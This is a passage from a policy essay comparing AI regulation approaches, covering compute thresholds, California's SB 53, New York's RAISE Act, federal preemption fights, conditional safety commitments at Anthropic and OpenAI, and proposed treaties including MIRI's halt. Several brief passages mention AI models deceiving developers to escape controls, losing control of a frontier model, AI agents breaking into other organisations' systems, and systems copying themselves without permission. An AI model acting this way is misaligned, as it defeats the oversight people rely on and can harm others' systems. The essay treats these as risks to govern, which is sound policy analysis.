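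The two thresholds mostly separated the largest models of 2023, or the generation expected next, from everything else. Neither marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so at least one model was over the EU's threshold before negotiators had agreed on it. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took more than 10^26, so at least one company had passed the higher threshold within about 16 months of Biden's order.

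Some capable models stayed below both thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 on math and programming tests.

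When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones, and this problem is likely to grow. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss it. Cheaper chips would also push a growing number of ordinary models over the threshold.

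In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks those duties address. These powers resemble the adjustments that let members of the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits. In California, the legislature would have to change the threshold, although from 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year. The hypotheticals objection is much stronger against California's arrangement than against the EU's, because a badly chosen threshold there stays in force until the legislature corrects it.

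### State laws that mostly ask for information

California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

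New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. As Salib describes it, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The penalties ran from $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the agreed changes lowered the maximum penalty to $3 million. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

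| Measure | What it requires or would require | Time from bill to duty | Conduct or information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Just under 12 months | Mostly information, though companies must keep their own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | About 22 months | Mostly information |
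| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits of developers | Audits from 2028 | Information, checked by outsiders |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Voluntary certification by approved private bodies, in return for protection in lawsuits | Not law by the end of 2025, the year of its introduction | Conduct, through incentives |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Registration and standards of conduct for AI auditors | Not law by the end of 2025, the year of its introduction | The conduct of auditors, not developers |

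California took less than a year to turn SB 53 from a bill into binding duties, but it had already spent most of 2024 arguing about SB 1047. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, the duties took 23 months. The measures in the table also leave the hardest work, such as audits, for later. A company can publish a plan as soon as it has written one, but an audit needs qualified auditors and some agreement on what they should check. Even if Illinois's audits begin on the first day of 2028, that will be two years after SB 53 took effect. Technical standards were a similar obstacle for Europe's high-risk rules.

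The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of what SB 53 covers. The law requires a report if a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. Published accounts describe no injuries. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue over whether it applied. Legislators writing in 2025 had anticipated loss of control, but they set a reporting threshold that the first serious case did not clearly meet.

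Colorado's AI act is the clearest example of an early AI law that failed. The state passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, taking an approach similar to the EU's original draft, and later postponed it to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the act. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The advocacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

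Colorado replaced its early AI law before the law applied to anyone. Objectors can take this as evidence that legislators acted too soon, but it also weakens their claim that early rules are hard to undo.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Salib objected that the United States would then have no law against AI catastrophes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt to attach such a measure to an unrelated bill also failed, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* reports.

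On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's list of such laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the duties California had imposed stayed in force.

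In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI. States could keep their general laws on fraud and child protection but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more balanced draft proposal. It would have blocked state rules on AI development and, in exchange, required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The new duties and the main limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

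In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. After the elections Trahan began rewriting it to override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any law overriding the states' AI rules.

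Speakers at a debate on 1 December still disagreed sharply about whether Congress should block state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A block would do little harm if Congress could respond quickly to a new danger, but its record so far gives little reason to expect that.

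### What the rules cost

Most figures on the cost of AI laws are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. The total is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. In the regulation that postponed these duties, the EU had admitted by 2026 that delays in producing standards and designating national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. Companies will not know the full cost until the duties apply.

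CCIA's chief economist gave a much larger figure in November 2025, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed. It also combines laws of every kind, so it can't be used to work out what a narrow reporting law like SB 53 costs the few companies it covers.

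## Preparing to regulate without fixing the rules

The European Union and Colorado both wrote detailed AI rules early and later had to postpone or replace them. Several proposals aim to shorten the response time by having governments prepare staff, tests, triggers or draft treaties now and decide later what to require of developers. Other people want governments to commit now to halting the development of superintelligence.

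### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for their strategy of building capacity now while holding off on heavy rules. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, but don't defend this assumption because others have debated it at length, so their essay has little to offer a reader who rejects it.

| Measure | What Winter and Bullock propose | What it would make possible later |
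|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies send sensitive test results to the government and publish the rest | Officials already know how to read the information |
| Whistleblower protection | Federal protection for staff who report serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law | The government hears about dangers that a company keeps quiet |
| Testing | A legal mandate and more money for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Officials can judge a model without relying on its developer |
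| Updatable definitions | An agency, instead of the legislature, defines "frontier model" | The rules can cover new kinds of models sooner |
| Security standards | Detailed voluntary standards, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts | A developer can hold back a dangerous model before anyone steals it |
| Hiring | Higher pay, faster recruitment and a reserve of outside experts | The government has people to call on in an emergency |

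Some of these measures would fill gaps in existing law. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees who work on catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a model as good at hacking as Mythos without warning anyone or breaking any law.

Their example of a bad definition is SB 1047's limit of $100 million in training costs, which California could have changed only by passing a new law. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the dollar figure to reassure small companies. The drawback of flexibility is that companies can't be sure whom a rule will cover next year.

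Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Their evidence is strongest for reporting. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Winter and Bullock admit that audits would be somewhat more burdensome, and that badly written whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets. Their claim is plausible for the measures they describe, but it is little guide to what those measures might cost after ten years of additions.

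The word "radical" refers to how much governments should spend. Winter and Bullock think almost no amount of money, effort or political capital would be too much. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it a thousand times over. This reasoning would support nearly any measure that might help, so it can't help a government decide which to fund first. Political capital is also limited, and a legislature that spends a session on one AI bill has less time for the others.

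The essay answers several objections, including that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them and that a government may use them against its opponents. Winter and Bullock rely on supervision by elected politicians, and they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. A power to make a company change its model could protect the public in a crisis, but a government could also use it to punish a company over a contract dispute, as they think the US government was doing to Anthropic. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. One reader of AI Frontiers, which published a short version of the argument, thought this would make it very difficult to build up the expert staff that the strategy needs.

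Winter and Bullock do not answer the objection that a government may build this capacity and never use it. In the short version, Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when AI is advanced enough to need regulation. Another reader replied that deciding when to act was the harder problem. These anonymous comments have no special authority, but the events of 2026 support them. The US government had a testing centre and clear reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, yet the president opposed binding rules. Winter and Bullock only briefly mention a possible remedy, rules that take effect when a stated event occurs.

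### Commitments with a trigger

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer making a conditional commitment promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will have certain protections in place or delay the model. In his main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with perhaps a 10% chance of success. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help from it. It must also protect the weights from terrorists. If it can't do both, it should not even store the model. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published later that year, Karnofsky suggested six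 capabilities that might serve as triggers.

People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on forecasts. Those who expect the capability next year expect the protections to start then, while those who think it will never appear expect to pay for little more than the tests. Developers also learn from the rule what to prepare, and testers learn what to look for.

Someone still has to measure the capability that triggers a conditional commitment. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, which nobody can allow, so developers use easier tasks, such as written questions. A model that fails these is probably far from the trigger, but passing does not show that a model has reached it. A model might also do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it had memorised the answers. Karnofsky recommended a safety margin, with protections beginning when a model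 seems close to the trigger.

Anthropic had to apply such a margin in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping with such weapons. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. He calls this the "grey zone". He had once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince governments. He now thinks a long time may pass between when nobody can show that a model is safe and when anyone can show that it is dangerous.

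People may also raise the threshold for action as models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, asks readers to imagine the triggers they would have written in 2020, such as a model that seems to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. The post says models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and concludes that companies should pause. But models reached these milestones without a catastrophe, so the triggers may simply have been poorly chosen, as the hypotheticals objection would predict.

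Enforcement is the other weak point. In 2024 Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He wanted outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination. He thought regulation based on tested commitments might be possible in about two years, but that it was too early to require particular commitments by law. He also accepted escape clauses that would let a company drop its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Conditional commitments are less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents than to sudden catastrophes, because each incident may be too small to reach the trigger.

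### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with their commitments

Anthropic's earlier policy set capability levels, listed the protections each one required and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause whether or not its competitors did. In the new policy, it argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

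Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the old policy always let Anthropic revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones, though he blames the company for giving the impression that they were binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and said people should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the abandoned commitments included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

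Karnofsky, who helped invent conditional commitments, repeated the hypotheticals objection when he explained where the promise failed. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough that it would have to keep state-backed hackers from stealing the weights. He saw no way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something just as drastic. He also thought that a lone pause during the grey zone would look like a false alarm, and he had come to believe that binding commitments were harder to get right than he had expected.

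But the old policy did change how Anthropic behaved. Karnofsky credits it with better defences against users who try to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Those defences needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a written goal got them to cooperate. He is less sure about its effect on security. The policy made the company concentrate on protecting model weights, perhaps at the expense of duller work that would have protected everything else.

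In the framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose danger was still "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI revised the framework in 2025 to put more weight on whether safeguards were adequate, during development as well as at release. On 1 September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking ability. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers but limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests.

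OpenAI identified the capability and took protective measures, much as a supporter of conditional commitments would want. But it also wrote the trigger for those measures, ran the process that applied it and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can see that OpenAI restricted Astra but can't easily tell whether the restrictions were sufficient.

The main difference between the two cases is how much each promise restricted the company. OpenAI kept its promise by withholding some features of a product it could still sell, while Anthropic abandoned one that might have kept it from building new models for years. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit what Karnofsky predicted in 2024 about voluntary promises and large profits. Both companies paused some of their training after the summer's break-ins without a specific pledge to do so, so pledges aren't the only thing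 that leads to restraint.

A law could make such promises firmer. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, but it lets them change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. To bind a company even when compliance is expensive, legislators would have to write the trigger and the consequence into the law and have someone other than the company do the measuring. This would require the testing capacity that Winter and Bullock want governments to build.

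### Treaty drafts for a crisis

Some researchers want to shorten the time between a crisis and an international agreement by drafting the text beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties made of separate modules, with red lines that governments have already agreed on. Because a treaty can't stop a runaway system, they also want shutdown procedures, ways to distribute urgent software fixes, and direct lines between rival governments. National AI safety institutes would get formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out. Governments would decide in advance which events trigger their emergency powers, subject to democratic control.

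Leicht thinks a broad treaty is nearly impossible to agree in advance, so he wants narrow proposals ready "in the drawer". He imagines heads of government meeting at two in the morning over a problem most of them had ignored a month earlier. They would not create a new institution that night, but they might adopt two pages written in the ordinary language of trade or security policy, especially if they could accept one part and reject the rest. He admits that such proposals will look incomplete and that experts will complain that their own worst fear is missing. He would still rather have many rough drafts than one polished treaty, because nobody knows which crisis will come.

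He also warns that crisis diplomacy can go badly. At Versailles in 1919, leaders sidelined their experts because the public wanted to punish Germany. A draft prepared in advance would give experts something to propose, but leaders could still ignore it.

Drafting in advance takes few resources, and nobody has to comply with a draft. But it saves less time than its supporters may hope, because an agreement that limits AI training also needs inspectors and monitoring equipment. Leicht concentrates on proposals and on making more governments aware of AI, while Wilkinson's group also wants to build some of the inspection and monitoring capacity.

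### The DNA moratorium of 1974

Biologists once adopted strict rules for a hypothetical danger and relaxed them within a few years. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

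In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They advised against the most dangerous experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

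Researchers then tested the fear and found that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and that joining viral DNA to bacterial DNA generally made the viral DNA less infectious. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or reduced the precautions they required.

Both sides can cite this history. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the alarm was a mistake, and the precautions did delay useful research. But the full moratorium lasted only about seven months, and biotechnology grew quickly afterwards. The scientists asked for a pause before anyone had been hurt, and the early rules did not become permanent.

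The NIH guidelines were easy to relax. They were a condition of research grants, so the agency could change them without a new law. Several bills introduced in Congress in 1977 would have written controls into law, but none passed. An expert committee reviewed the guidelines regularly, and the scientists bound by them had a strong incentive to produce evidence that the danger was small.

AI would be harder to handle this way. The biologists of 1974 depended mostly on public grants, and few of them ran companies. Frontier developers use private money and compete for customers, so the government can't control them by withholding grants. Biologists could also test their main fear safely, using mice and weakened bacteria. Nobody knows of an equally convincing small experiment to show whether people could control a superintelligent system. The NIH also only had to loosen its rules, which the scientists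 wanted. A regulator that has to tighten rules as the evidence gets worse will meet more resistance.

### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. It responds to the fear that early rules will outlive their purpose, because supporters have to win a new vote to keep them. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 included a three-year sunset clause.

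Expiry dates can fail either by ending a law too soon or by not ending it at all, as two American examples show. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because its supporters could not pass a renewal. Congress also put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent. Whether a law survives may therefore depend more on which side has the votes than on what people have learned.

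In the invented example used earlier to show the value of preparation, an early rule had an expected cost of 2.4 if legislators reliably repealed it when the danger proved unreal, compared with 3.1 for preparing and waiting. Now suppose the rule has a chance q of expiring even though the danger is real, and that the full harm of 100 then follows. The expected cost becomes 2 + 0.1 × [4 × (1 − q) + 100 × q], or 2.4 + 9.6q, so the early rule loses its advantage once q exceeds about 7%. A legislature as divided as Congress might well fail to renew a useful rule more often than that.

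A scheduled review avoids some of this risk, because the rule stays in force while experts examine it. The Montreal Protocol combined regular reviews with a quick way to tighten its limits. A review that can only recommend changes, like the yearly one under SB 53, is much weaker.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI want a fully preemptive rule. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades.

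| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites | Banned |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Banned |
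| Using existing AI systems; building self-driving cars and other specialised AI | Allowed |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation that the paper estimates for DeepSeek's R1, so developers could no longer train new models on the scale of many existing ones. The rule would reach well beyond the largest companies, because sixteen leading chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to find existing chips and give inspectors physical access to them. The coalition would respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt their projects by unspecified means.

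The ban on research follows from the limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, three years from now a training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would take 27 times as many operations today. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

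Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might reveal secrets, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they expect a greater danger of tyranny if a private company builds superintelligence first. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They add that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but might not be long enough.

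They reply to people who want to pause later that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. Chips will also have spread further by then. These are good reasons to expect a later halt to be harder, but they justify a halt now only for someone who also thinks the danger is likely enough to outweigh the losses from halting.

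The draft would let leaders change the limits on training, but ending the halt would be much harder. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success in solving the problems of keeping AI aligned with human aims, and agreement among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence. If the danger were not real, people might still need many years to show that, and they would have to do so without building the systems in question. The biologists of 1975 could end their moratorium after seven months because they could resume the work in stages and learn from it.

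Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They therefore propose moving in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries. They think people could support these first steps without accepting the whole plan.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for something narrower. More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that AI must never cross, with effective enforcement. The call left the choice of limits to governments, but its suggestions included barring AI from controlling nuclear weapons and preventing systems from copying themselves without human permission.

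The deadline left governments about 15 months. Canada's invitation had led to a signed landmine treaty in 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China didn't join it. In early December 2026 there was no sign of a binding agreement on red lines. The United States and China had agreed only to talk, and the White House accord was voluntary. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the UN generally can't override governments on technology.

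Governments would give up very little by accepting a red line against something that no country is known to want, such as AI control of nuclear weapons. A limit on AI systems that improve themselves would matter more, but the leading developers are working towards such systems. The proposals could still be useful if the deadline is missed, because diplomats could put them into the modular treaties that Wilkinson's group wants to have ready.

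### Comparing the proposals

Nobody has measured the costs or the time savings of these proposals on a common scale, so the entries below are rough judgments.

| Proposal | Cost if the danger is unreal | Time saved if it is real | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Public money and some paperwork | Possibly years of hiring and developing tests | Easy |
| Conditional rule in law | Testing, plus the protections if a false alarm triggers them | Most of the time needed to pass a law after the evidence appears | Moderate, easier if an agency sets the trigger |
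| Developer's own conditional promise | Small for the public | Some, if the developer keeps it | Very easy, which is its main weakness |
| Ready-drafted treaty | Experts' time | Months of drafting | Nothing to reverse until governments adopt it |
| Early rule with a sunset clause | Compliance until the rule expires | The whole response, if the rule fits the danger | Automatic, even if the danger is real |
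| Agreement on red lines | Small for uses nobody wants, larger for others | Negotiations on what to forbid, but not on inspection | Difficult, because many countries must agree |
| MIRI's halt | Very large, perhaps for decades | The whole response, if countries join and comply | Difficult, because it needs broad agreement that AI is safe |

The cheapest proposals mostly save time on technical and legal work. They do little to overcome a government's unwillingness to act, which was the main obstacle in Washington during 2026. A conditional rule helps more, because legislators vote before they know which company the rule will affect or who will be in office. But they still have to be willing to pass it, and a later majority can repeal it.

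Winter and Bullock say the capacity they want takes years to build, so their strategy would help much less if the harm came in 2027. Someone who expects it that soon has more reason to favour an immediate pause, although MIRI's treaty would also need negotiations and inspectors. Someone who expects it in the 2040s can begin with hiring and testing and lose little. The proposals conflict least in their first steps. Transparency is an early stage of MIRI's plan and the first item on Winter and Bullock's list, though MIRI wants it to lead to a halt, while Winter and Bullock want to keep that decision open.
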